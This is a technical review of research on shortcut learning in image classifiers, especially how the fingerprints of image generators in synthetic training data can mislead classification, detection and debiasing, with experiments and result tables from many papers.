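Early in training, vision networks tend to learn low frequencies first, unless another part of the spectrum separates the classes more easily. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated artificial images in four classes, one of which contained waves from a single frequency band. ResNet-18 learned this class first whichever band the team chose, including the highest.

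The team then looked for similar shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the classifier's loss increased. They then filtered images from all ten classes to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most, and tested the classifier on the filtered images. ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% on unfiltered images. It recognised 54% of container ships and labelled 19% of the other images as container ships. For several other classes, it recognised almost no images, so the shortcuts were specific to certain classes.

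Such a shortcut can hide a failure or cause one, depending on the test. The team built a new set of drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions, pairing each original class with a related one. ResNet-18 recognised only 3% of horses, which have a zebra's shape but not its stripes. It recognised 43% of fishing vessels, whose texture resembles that of container ships, against an average of 37% for all ten classes. Above-average performance on new images may therefore mean only that the shortcut is also present in them.

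Neither larger networks nor standard image augmentation reliably removed the shortcuts. The augmentation method AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer, was also susceptible. When images contained only frequencies selected for a ResNet-18, the transformer recognised 92% of container ships and mislabelled 25% of the other images as container ships.

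### The dispute over texture bias

The best-known evidence that networks favour local detail comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four convolutional networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet chose it 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

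The training data strongly influenced this preference. The team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Small regions of ordinary photographs also contain a lot of class information that repainting removes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70% of the time, but only 10% after repainting.

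Critics argue that the way the conflicting pictures were made favoured texture. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that ResNet-50's preference for texture weakened steadily as the background faded to white. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the transferred textures retained some shape and colour. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

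Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table shows what share of their original accuracy 20 people and several networks kept after each change. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, and the last three networks are transformers.

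| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP's ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that relied mainly on texture should cope well with shuffled image pieces, since each piece keeps its texture. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces were shuffled, which is good evidence against a simple texture bias. But shuffling removed more shape than smoothing removed texture. In the team's own checks, shuffling into a six-by-six grid left 18% of the measured shape, while smoothing left 52% of the measured texture. Shuffling also creates artificial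 edges between the pieces. And the basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy after smoothing, while people lost 2%, so it still depended on fine surface detail more than people did.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original pictures with conflicting shape and texture were hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's class for 21%. A percentage based only on those answers is a poor measure of how well a network uses either cue. With clearer images that contained only shape or only texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. However, this test measures how well a network can use each cue on its own, not which cue it follows when the two disagree.

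These results make it unlikely that convolutional networks have a fixed texture bias. Training matters at least as much as design, since the ResNet-50 with modern training resembled the plain ViT more than it resembled the same network with basic training. Transformers also differ from one another, as Kim and colleagues found when Swin responded more strongly to shape than the plain ViT did. The task matters too, because when Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, it relied on texture much more than it did with everyday photographs. All these tests concern visible textures that belong to the object or scene, so they don't show whether a network would use a generator's much fainter trace.

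### A signal hidden between two networks

CycleGAN provides a striking example of networks using a nearly invisible signal. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network, M, turned photographs into maps, and another, A, turned maps into photographs. Discriminators checked that the outputs looked realistic. A further term in the loss, called cycle consistency, required each image to survive the trip there and back:

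‖A(M(x)) − x‖ + ‖M(A(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map. This is an impossible demand if the maps contain only what maps normally show, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the networks reproduced new photographs almost exactly. On one white roof, a pattern of black dots returned in the right places, although the map in between showed that area as plain grey.

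Strong contrast enhancement revealed a fine pattern in areas of the generated maps that looked plain. A real map had no such pattern. The team added noise to the generated maps to find out where the information about the photographs was. Random noise of only about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly over two pixels or more had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in weak, high-frequency detail.

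The signal was surprisingly orderly. The team edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, A produced a photograph with both trees. Each edit changed the map well beyond the tree's location, but A could still draw a tree without the distant changes.

Chu and colleagues could also make network A produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map. The pattern they needed became weaker as training went on, because A grew more sensitive to hidden signals while M learned to write them.

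The experiment shows that convolutional networks can learn, through ordinary gradient descent, to read detailed information from changes that people don't notice. It is much weaker evidence that a perception model would do so. CycleGAN's loss encouraged hiding information, because the discriminators penalised maps that visibly contained parts of a photograph, while cycle consistency penalised any loss of information. The two generators also trained together, so they could develop a shared code. A perception model usually trains on finished images from a generator that wasn't trained to help it. The generator's fingerprint is a by-product, and it helps the perception model only if it happens to vary with the correct answer.

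## When being generated predicts the answer

A fingerprint is most likely to mislead a perception model when it predicts the label. Suppose a factory has many photographs of sound products but few of faulty ones, and an engineer adds generated images of faulty products to the training set. Every generated image then shows a faulty product, while most real images show sound ones. A network can do well on held-out images from the same collection by detecting the generator's fingerprint instead of the faults. In use, however, every image is real and lacks the fingerprint, so the network may classify faulty products as sound.

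### One generated class and one real class

*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) tests this case on holographic labels that the company Authentic Vision makes to show a product is genuine. Customers check a label by scanning it with a phone. Peeling the label off exposes a diagonal grid called the void pattern, and the perception model has to classify each scan as authentic or void.

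The team had about 240,000 authentic and 20,000 void scans for training, and 29,438 scans of other labels for testing. They trained two generators, BicycleGAN (a GAN) and Palette (a diffusion model), to turn a factory picture of a label into an imitation of a phone scan. They trained a separate copy of each generator for each class and produced 50,000 images per class. The classifier was EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it five times on each combination of data and tested it only on real images. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

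| Authentic training images | Void training images | Authentic scans correct | Void scans correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Palette | Palette | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |

These figures are for pictures cropped to the hologram. On uncropped pictures, the classifier trained on authentic-class images generated by BicycleGAN and real void images labeled nearly every scan void, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 50%.

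The two BicycleGAN rows make it fairly clear that the classifier learned to label real images as void when only the void training images were real. When both classes came from BicycleGAN, it recognised 99% of real authentic scans, so the generated authentic images were good enough to learn from. Accuracy on authentic scans fell to 12% when real void images replaced the generated ones, even though this change should have improved the training set.

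Palette did less damage than BicycleGAN, and its authentic images were closer to real scans, with an FID of 11.6 against 22.7. This would be expected if the source of Palette's images was harder to recognise, but the Palette result is not entirely reliable because its two class accuracies average 69%, not the 76% given in the paper.

The drop in void accuracy when both classes were generated is harder to explain. Each class had its own copy of the generator, and the two copies produced images with visibly different spectra, so the fingerprint could still have predicted the class. But the generated void patterns also had flaws. Some real void patterns cover only a small part of the label, and BicycleGAN never drew one like that. Palette appeared to have memorised some of its void training images and put the pattern in the same place each time. Either flaw could make a classifier miss real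 void patterns even if it had not learned a shortcut.

Wimmer and colleagues then tried to remove the fingerprint in two ways, by subtracting the average spectral difference between generated and real images and by targeting the spectral peaks. For the classifier trained on BicycleGAN's authentic images and real void images, the first method raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 62%, although the paper's text reports no improvement. The second lowered it to 51%. The table gives the same figures after removal for Palette, which looks like a copying error.

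Neither method changed the fingerprint much, so the experiment can't show what would happen without it. The second method also altered colours and brightness, and it cut accuracy on void scans from 69% to 14% when both classes came from BicycleGAN.

The classifier clearly learned to recognise the images' source, but we can't tell from the experiment which cues it used. BicycleGAN's pictures were blurrier than real scans, and the team had enlarged and shrunk them to fit the generator. Blur that affects only one class is as useful a shortcut as an added pattern. When a generator destroys detail, a model can therefore fail because it can't learn that detail or because it uses the detail's absence to predict the label.

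### Generated stand-ins for old classes

The same problem arises when a model has to learn new classes over time but can't keep the earlier photographs, for instance because of privacy rules. If it trains only on the new classes, it forgets the old ones. In generative replay, a generator supplies the images of the old classes, so every real image in the training data belongs to a new class.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) tests this with Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator whose prompts came from detailed descriptions of the original photographs. The table gives accuracy on real test images, averaged over all stages of training. The last column is for DREAM, the correction the paper proposes.

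| Dataset and number of stages | All classes real | No old-class images | Generated old classes | With DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 stages | 91.1% | 42.8% | 55.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 stages | 70.5% | 24.7% | 33.3% | 69.7% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 10 stages | 77.1% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 76.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 stages | 58.6% | 20.1% | 24.7% | 52.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the generated images were only slightly better than having no old-class images at all. After the last stage, the network assigned most photographs of old classes to the ten newest ones. Yet it had not forgotten the old classes. When told which group of ten classes a photograph belonged to, it chose the right one more than 80% of the time. (The paper's text and table disagree about the exact figure.)

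The paper explains the failure with a simple model. Let new classes have the label y = +1 and old ones y = −1. An image's features are the sum of a content part, ±c, and a source part, ±g, where +g means real. In training, the two parts always have the same sign, so every image has the features

z = y(c + g)

and a linear classifier learns weights proportional to c + g. A real photograph of an old class has the features −c + g, a combination that never occurred in training. If c and g are perpendicular, its score is proportional to

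(c + g) · (−c + g) = |g|² − |c|²

A positive score means "new". If the source part is twice as long as the content part, the score is 4 − 1 = 3, and the classifier gets the photograph wrong. If the source part is half as long, the score is ¼ − 1 = −¾, and the classifier is right. In the simple model, a readable source therefore causes this error only when the source part is longer than the content part.

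Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (32.7%) as with Qwen-Image (33.3%), a better generator released several years later. Using one generator for half the classes and the other for the rest raised accuracy to 39.2% on average, possibly because the two left different traces in their images.

DREAM uses the new classes, for which it has both real and generated images, to estimate how the two sources differ. It then shifts their features to a common centre and shrinks them by 80% along the five directions in which the sources differ most. Although DREAM estimated these directions from new classes alone, the correction halved the average distance between real and generated images of old classes. Much of the difference is therefore shared across classes, as one would expect of a fingerprint. Completely removing the five directions lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 56.9%,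 so they evidently also carried information about content.

This is strong evidence of a source shortcut with a recent generator, but the shortcut may not have been an upsampling pattern. CIFAR-100 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and shrinking a generated picture to that size removes most of its finest detail. The network could instead have used broader differences in colour, sharpness or composition.

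Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, found the same failure with much cruder images, made by running a classifier in reverse. They trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and then on ten more, using synthetic images in place of real photographs of the first ten. In the network's features, real photographs of the old classes ended up closer to real photographs of the new classes than to synthetic images of the old classes. To address this, they left the synthetic images out of the loss that teaches the new classes, so that telling real from synthetic would not lower that loss.

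### Why generated images can't fully balance a biased dataset

Generated images can also create a shortcut when every class contains both real and generated examples. Engineers often add generated images to correct a bias in the data. If most landbirds in a collection appear on land and most waterbirds on water, a network may learn the background instead of the bird. Adding generated landbirds on water and waterbirds on land makes the background useless as a cue on its own, but the network can still predict the label by combining the background with whether the image is real or generated.

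Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images can't prevent this. Let Y be the label, B the background and G the source. If one class is more common on one background and another class is more common on the other, then however many generated images one adds,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

so background and source together still carry information about the label.

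The proof needs only four counts. Let M and N be the numbers of real landbirds on land and on water, and M′ and N′ the numbers of real waterbirds on land and on water. The bias means that M > N and N′ > M′. If the label were independent of background and source together, landbirds would make up the same share of the real photographs on land as of those on water:

M / (M + M′) = N / (N + N′)

which simplifies to M·N′ = N·M′. But M is larger than N, and N′ is larger than M′, so the left side must be larger. Generated images change none of these four numbers, so they can't make the two sides equal.

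Suppose a collection contains 95 real landbirds on land and 5 on water, and 95 real waterbirds on water and 5 on land. An engineer adds 90 generated birds to each of the two rare groups:

| Group | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 90 | 95 |

The groups are now equal in size, and a rule that uses only the background or only the source is right half the time. A rule that uses both can do much better by following the background in real images and doing the opposite in generated ones, so that land means landbird in a real image and waterbird in a generated one. This rule gets 95 + 95 + 90 + 90 = 370 of the 380 training images right, or 97%. The ten it gets wrong are all the real birds in the rare groups, the birds the engineer was trying to help.

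The theorem describes the data and doesn't predict what a network will learn. A network can't apply the rule unless it can tell generated images from real ones. Even then, this shortcut is harder to learn than the one in the security labels, where the source alone was enough, because here neither the source nor the background helps by itself. A linear classifier that receives the two as separate cues therefore can't use them at all. A deep network can combine them, but its bias towards simple cues might lead it to use the bird instead.

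Another approach is to spread the same 180 generated birds evenly, with 45 in each group. Then the source doesn't predict the label, and among generated images the background doesn't either. But the real images are as biased as before, and the background alone still predicts the label correctly for 280 of the 380 images. A network could learn to classify generated images by the bird and real ones by the background.

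The only way to satisfy the equation is to change the real photographs in the collection. Without new ones, that means discarding 180 of the 200, which leaves five in each group.

### Does the order of training matter?

To keep a network from exploiting the source, Qraitem and colleagues trained it first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the biased real images, so it never had to fit both sources at once. They compared this with the two ways of mixing, using ResNet-50, images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same number of generated images each time. The table gives results for a collection of dog and bird images in which 95% to 99.9% of each class had its usual background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the network does worst.

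| Training | Real images, worst group | Real images, average | Generated images, worst group | Generated images, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% | | |
| Generated images added to rare groups | 59.5% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| Generated images spread evenly | 48.9% | 76.8% | 80.7% | 91.1% |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 96.3% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% | | |

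Both ways of mixing clearly worked better than training on real images alone, so any shortcut they introduced did less harm than the original bias. Training in two stages worked better still. Comparing it with mixing in the evenly spread images is especially informative, because the two methods use the same kinds of data and differ mainly in the order of training.

The results on generated images also fit the arithmetic above. When the generated images were spread evenly across groups, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on generated images and 48.9% on real ones, as expected if the network relied on the animal in generated images and the background in real ones. When generated images were added only to rare groups, worst-group accuracy on generated images was lower, at 68.7%. This fits a network that partly followed the reversed rule, since it would misclassify generated animals in their usual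 surroundings.

The team also plotted the networks' features in two dimensions. Real and generated images formed separate clusters with either kind of mixing, but were closer together with two-stage training. The mixed networks' features therefore carried information about whether an image was real or generated, though the networks may not have used it. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer are slightly more direct evidence. In one generated picture, the mixed networks responded to a dog's paw that had three toes instead of four.

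None of this shows that the networks used low-level traces. A missing toe is an error of content, and Stable Diffusion's pictures also differ from photographs in style and composition. Training in two stages also helps by ending with real images, which adapts the network to the kind of picture in the test. Reversing the order removed that advantage and lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 59.6%.

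In a further experiment on a collection of faces, the team degraded the generated images with pixelation, blur and noise, which should have erased much of any fine fingerprint. Worst-group accuracy fell by 5.6 to 7.3 percentage points for all three methods, and the two-stage method kept its lead. If the mixed networks had depended mainly on a fine fingerprint, one might expect them to have improved. But the degradation also made generated images easier to recognise in a new way, so the test doesn't settle whether the networks depended mainly on the fingerprint.

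Later studies also find that generated images can reduce bias, but they use the images in different ways. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) also trains on generated images before real ones and reports an average gain of 2.4% over the method of Qraitem and colleagues. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) adds generated images for under-represented groups and reports better results than methods that only change the training objective. Its method aims to keep the new images as close as possible to the original photographs, which should also make their source harder to recognise.

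The effect of order looks even larger in a medical study. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in slices from chest scans. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, to measure performance in ten groups defined by sex and age. They generated 40,000 slices with a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, spread evenly over the groups and both diagnoses.

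| Training | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same real slices mixed with generated ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Generated slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The generated slices did harm when the team mixed them with only 500 real ones. Almost the same number of real slices was enough when the network trained on them after the generated ones. The source shortcut is not the only explanation, because 500 real slices have little influence on a network when mixed with 40,000 generated ones, but are the only training data in a separate final stage.

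The claim that the method needs only a hundredth of the real data is also overstated, because the generator was trained on 62,829 real slices. Those slices came from the part of the collection that the study describes as its held-out test data, so the generated slices may have passed on information about the test images.

### Giving every class both sources

The simplest precaution is to include real and generated images of every class in the same proportion and to process them identically. Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, did this with 4,896 brain scans in four classes (three kinds of tumour and no tumour). He trained a separate StyleGAN2 for each of the twelve combinations of class and viewing direction, and added one or two generated scans for every real one.

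Real and generated scans went through the same steps, in an order that avoided introducing small differences between them. For example, the background was set to black before resizing, because resizing first would have blended background brightness into the edge of the brain and could have revealed which scans were generated.

Adding generated scans had little benefit, but it did not cause a collapse like the one seen with the security labels. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did not improve. A small convolutional network improved slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant. MobileViTV2, which combines convolutions with a transformer, gained 1.0 percentage point when the added scans had passed a filter and matched the real ones in number.

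Equal proportions don't remove every shortcut. Each class still had its own generators, and the security labels showed that two copies of the same generator can leave different spectra. A network could learn a class from the real scans but recognise it in the generated scans by the generator's fingerprint. This wouldn't directly harm performance on real scans, but the network would learn nothing about tumours from the generated ones. A single generator for all classes would avoid this, as long as its fingerprint didn't vary with the prompt.

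### Generated objects in real scenes

For object detection, a picture can be partly real and partly generated. An engineer who needs photographs of rare obstacles on a road can have a model inpaint them, or cut them out of other photographs and paste them in. The model then has to find the object and draw a box around it, so a trace that covers only the object gives away the answer. Where the trace lies depends on the method:

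| Method | Where the trace lies | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, with the whole picture decoded | Everywhere | That the picture contains an added object |
| Inpainting, with the original background restored | Inside the mask | The object's position and outline |
| Inpainting a square crop and putting it back | In a square around the object | The object's approximate position |
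| Pasting a cut-out from another photograph | At the seam, and in any mismatch of noise or sharpness | The object's position and outline |

If all the pictures without added objects are untouched photographs, the model can use a trace across the whole frame to infer that there is something to find, though not where to draw the box. Passing those photographs through the same autoencoder would remove that clue.

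Restoring the original background made tests of forensic classifiers fairer, but in training data for object detection it could strengthen the shortcut by leaving the generator's trace only where the object is. One could instead decode the whole frame, or inpaint some patches of empty road so a generated patch no longer implies an object. Blending the edges of a pasted object can hide the seam, but it doesn't change the texture inside.

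The trace inside the mask is strong enough for a classifier to learn. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a forensic classifier, again an EfficientNet, on crops of the inpainted region alone, and it classified 88.7% of test crops correctly. On full pictures with the original background restored, a classifier trained on ordinary inpainting scored 59.5%, and one trained on restored pictures scored 67.2%. The trace is therefore easier to detect in a crop of the inpainted region than in a full picture. Object-detection models typically judge many small regions separately, which is more like classifying crops than classifying full pictures.

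In the same experiments, further training on ordinary inpainted pictures taught the forensic classifier B-Free to rely on the easier cue, a trace across the whole frame, instead of a local one. Its accuracy on pictures with restored backgrounds fell from 81.1% to 62.8%.

There is less evidence on perception models, and it mostly concerns testing. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) inpainted strange objects into photographs of roads and ran existing object detectors on them. One of these, Grounding DINO, looks for whatever a text prompt describes. Prompted with "object", it missed 14% of the real objects in 179 photographs and 16% of the inpainted ones in 3,539 edited versions. But its boxes fitted the inpainted objects much less well, and its average precision fell from 55% to 20%.

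The models tended to miss objects in the same scenes whether the objects were real or inpainted, and an object's position mattered more than what it was. Models trained mainly on photographs can therefore find generated objects about as often as real ones. This doesn't show whether a model trained on generated objects would find real ones.

Faster R-CNN, an older model, detected 62% of the inpainted objects but only 21% of the real ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator's trace, because the inpainted objects were of different kinds and the model also drew three times as many false boxes per picture on the edited photographs.

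A model trained on such pictures could exploit traces of how they were edited. The team passed a 512 by 512 pixel square, centred on the object, through the inpainting model and put it back into the photograph. The decoder's trace would therefore fill a square with the same centre as the correct box. In a second dataset, they chose a square 128, 256 or 512 pixels wide according to the object's size and enlarged the smaller squares before inpainting, so the amount of resizing could reveal roughly how large the box should be. These cues did no harm when the pictures were used to test existing models.

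Mütze and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding inpainted objects to the training set improved Faster R-CNN. The gain shows that the model learned something useful from the objects, but it could still have relied on the generator's trace for some of its answers. One could test this by comparing the model's results on real objects with its results on the same objects after an autoencoder round trip, and by comparing its results on empty patches of road with and without the trace.

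### Telling the network which pixels to use

Whoever makes a composite picture knows which parts came from where. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this record to train the network. A mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. For a picture x with the correct class y, the training loss is

L = L_class + α · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖²

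where L_class is the usual classification loss, f_y is the network's score for class y and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Multiplying it by 1 − M keeps only the pixels outside the object, so the network pays a penalty whenever those pixels affect its answer.

The team tested this on Waterbirds, an image dataset with the same bias as the landbird and waterbird example. A diffusion model had edited the training images to vary the backgrounds. Editing alone raised accuracy from 62.2% to 71.4%, and adding the penalty raised it to 80.7%. Accuracy rose much less on two datasets without such a strong background bias, from 71.7% to 72.0% on images of 200 bird species and from 83.5% to 84.4% on images of wild animals.

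A related experiment used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another without a generator. The network was trained only on the names of bird species and then had to locate the birds. The penalty raised its average score from 62.3% to 65.1%. Using a random mask instead lowered the score to 60.5%, and penalizing the whole picture lowered it to 61.1%. The benefit therefore came from using each pixel's source, not from smaller gradients in general.

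The Waterbirds result doesn't show how much of the problem was the generator's trace, because the penalty discourages the network from using anything outside the bird, and in this dataset the background itself is a powerful misleading cue. The mask can also miss traces on the bird. To find the edited area, the team compared each picture with its original and marked the pixels that had changed most. If the editing model decoded the whole frame, it changed the bird's pixels too, but too slightly for the mask to include them, so the network can still use any trace the decoder left there.

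## When every training image is generated

When every training image comes from the same generator, all classes share its fingerprint, so recognising it doesn't help a network predict the label, and the shortcut described in the previous section disappears. Yet classifiers trained this way often do far worse on photographs than on new images from the same generator, sometimes by more than 80 percentage points.

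### What can still go wrong

Losing a regularity that all the training images share doesn't always do much harm, as Jo and Bengio found when they deleted the same frequencies from every training image. But training also fits a network's filters to the detail in its training images. If a generator smooths all feathers, training may scale a filter to suit smooth feathers, so that it responds too strongly to real ones, even though smoothness never distinguished one species from another.

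The fingerprint can also vary with the class. A generator may make one kind of error in fur and another in polished metal, so a network could learn to recognise cats partly by the errors in their fur. These errors are a true shortcut because they predict the label in training but are missing from photographs. Regardless of the fingerprint, the network also can't learn detail that the generator never rendered.

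Some early evidence of the filter problem comes from batch normalisation, which rescales each filter response h to

ĥ = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and spread of that response over the training images, and γ and β are learned. Suppose a filter for fine detail has an average response of 2 and a spread of 1 on generated images, but an average of 3 on photographs because they contain more grain. A typical photograph then gives (3 − 2)/1 = 1 where a typical training image gave 0, and every later layer works with shifted input.

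Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, trained a ResNet-18 on images of ten ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time. They then recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics μ and σ on unlabelled photographs. This raised accuracy on photographs from 70.6% to 76.4% in the simplest set-up, and by 3.8 to 5.6 points in the others. The learned weights didn't change, so detail missing from the generated images can't explain the errors that the correction fixed. But differences in colour or background could also shift μ and σ, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the fingerprint alone.

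Features learned through ordinary class training don't seem to automatically retain information about an image's source. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) found that real and generated CIFAR-10 images occupied different regions of feature space in a network trained to separate them, but overlapped heavily in a standard classifier. That comparison used two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences, and the classifier was trained only on real photographs.

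### What a score on generated images guarantees

If photographs and generated images were nearly indistinguishable, a low error rate on one would guarantee a low error rate on the other. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use the standard inequality

|error on real − error on generated| ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of labelled images. A forensic classifier supplies a lower limit for d. Say it flags a share t of generated images and a share f of photographs. Its accuracy on equal numbers of both is a = (t + 1 − f)/2, so t − f = 2a − 1, and d must be at least that large. A forensic classifier with 95% accuracy therefore puts d at 0.90 or more, and the inequality then allows a model with 1% error on generated images to have 91% error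 on photographs.

A network trained only on generated images won't necessarily come to rely on their fingerprints. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tested both the worst case and the usual one. They had a model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used four current generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, to make new images from the descriptions. For the worst case, they deliberately trained a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted ones. The network misclassified about 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs, so it would have looked excellent if tested on generated images alone.

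No one would train such a network by accident. When the team trained 90 networks of different designs in the normal way, on generated images only, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs (r² = 0.92). The data alone would have allowed a network to do well on generated images and fail on photographs, so something about how networks learn usually prevents this. But the correlation only helps to rank networks trained on one generator's images. It can't be used to predict how accurate the best of them will be on photographs, or to choose a generator.

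### Photographs partly redrawn by a generator

One way to separate a generator's technical faults from its choice of content is to have it redraw photographs. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, after finding that generated images were worse training data than photographs anyone could have found on the web.

Researchers started with a CLIP network trained on LAION-2B, the same two billion captioned web images from which Stable Diffusion learned. They trained it further on either images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or photographs retrieved from LAION-2B by searching for the class names. They then tested the resulting features by fitting a linear classifier on each task's real training photographs. On FGVC-Aircraft, which tests the ability to distinguish aircraft models, further training on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from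 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%.

Many generated aircraft had the wrong engines or wheels. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew another arrangement. Some of its pictures also had technical faults such as blurred edges. To find out which kind of fault mattered, the team added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, guided by a prompt with the class name. They did this at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. At low strengths, the redrawn picture keeps the aircraft and its position but has the generator's fine detail. From about 0.6, the engines and wheels start to change as well.

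On Aircraft, accuracy fell at every strength, but on ImageNet it didn't fall significantly until a strength of about 0.5. Lost detail explains this difference more easily than reliance on a fingerprint does, because the same generator redrew both sets and should have left much the same trace in each. Two similar aircraft may differ only in small parts that are easily damaged, while a tabby cat is still recognizable after heavy redrawing. But similar classes are also easier to confuse when any features shift, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

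Even strongly redrawn photographs were better training data than wholly generated images. At a redrawing strength of 0.5, the advantage on Aircraft was large, and it persisted above 0.6, where the redrawing had damaged the parts that identify an aircraft. Geng and colleagues suspect that the original photographs' composition still helped. Pictures redrawn this heavily should carry nearly the full fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't explain the gap that remains at these strengths. But the prompts also differed, since the redrawn pictures used only the class name and the generated ones used captions from a language model.

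Stable Diffusion removes noise from latent codes, so every redrawn photograph also went through its autoencoder. The team didn't test a strength of zero, which would have passed the photographs through the autoencoder without any denoising. Some of the loss at 0.1 may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the denoiser.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, avoided this ambiguity by using EDM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. They used a version trained on CIFAR-10 to redraw the CIFAR-10 photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs reached 89.5% accuracy on real test images. Accuracy fell to 88.8%, 87.4% and 85.8% with training photographs redrawn from 30, 50 and 70 of EDM's 100 steps, and to 84.2% with wholly generated images.

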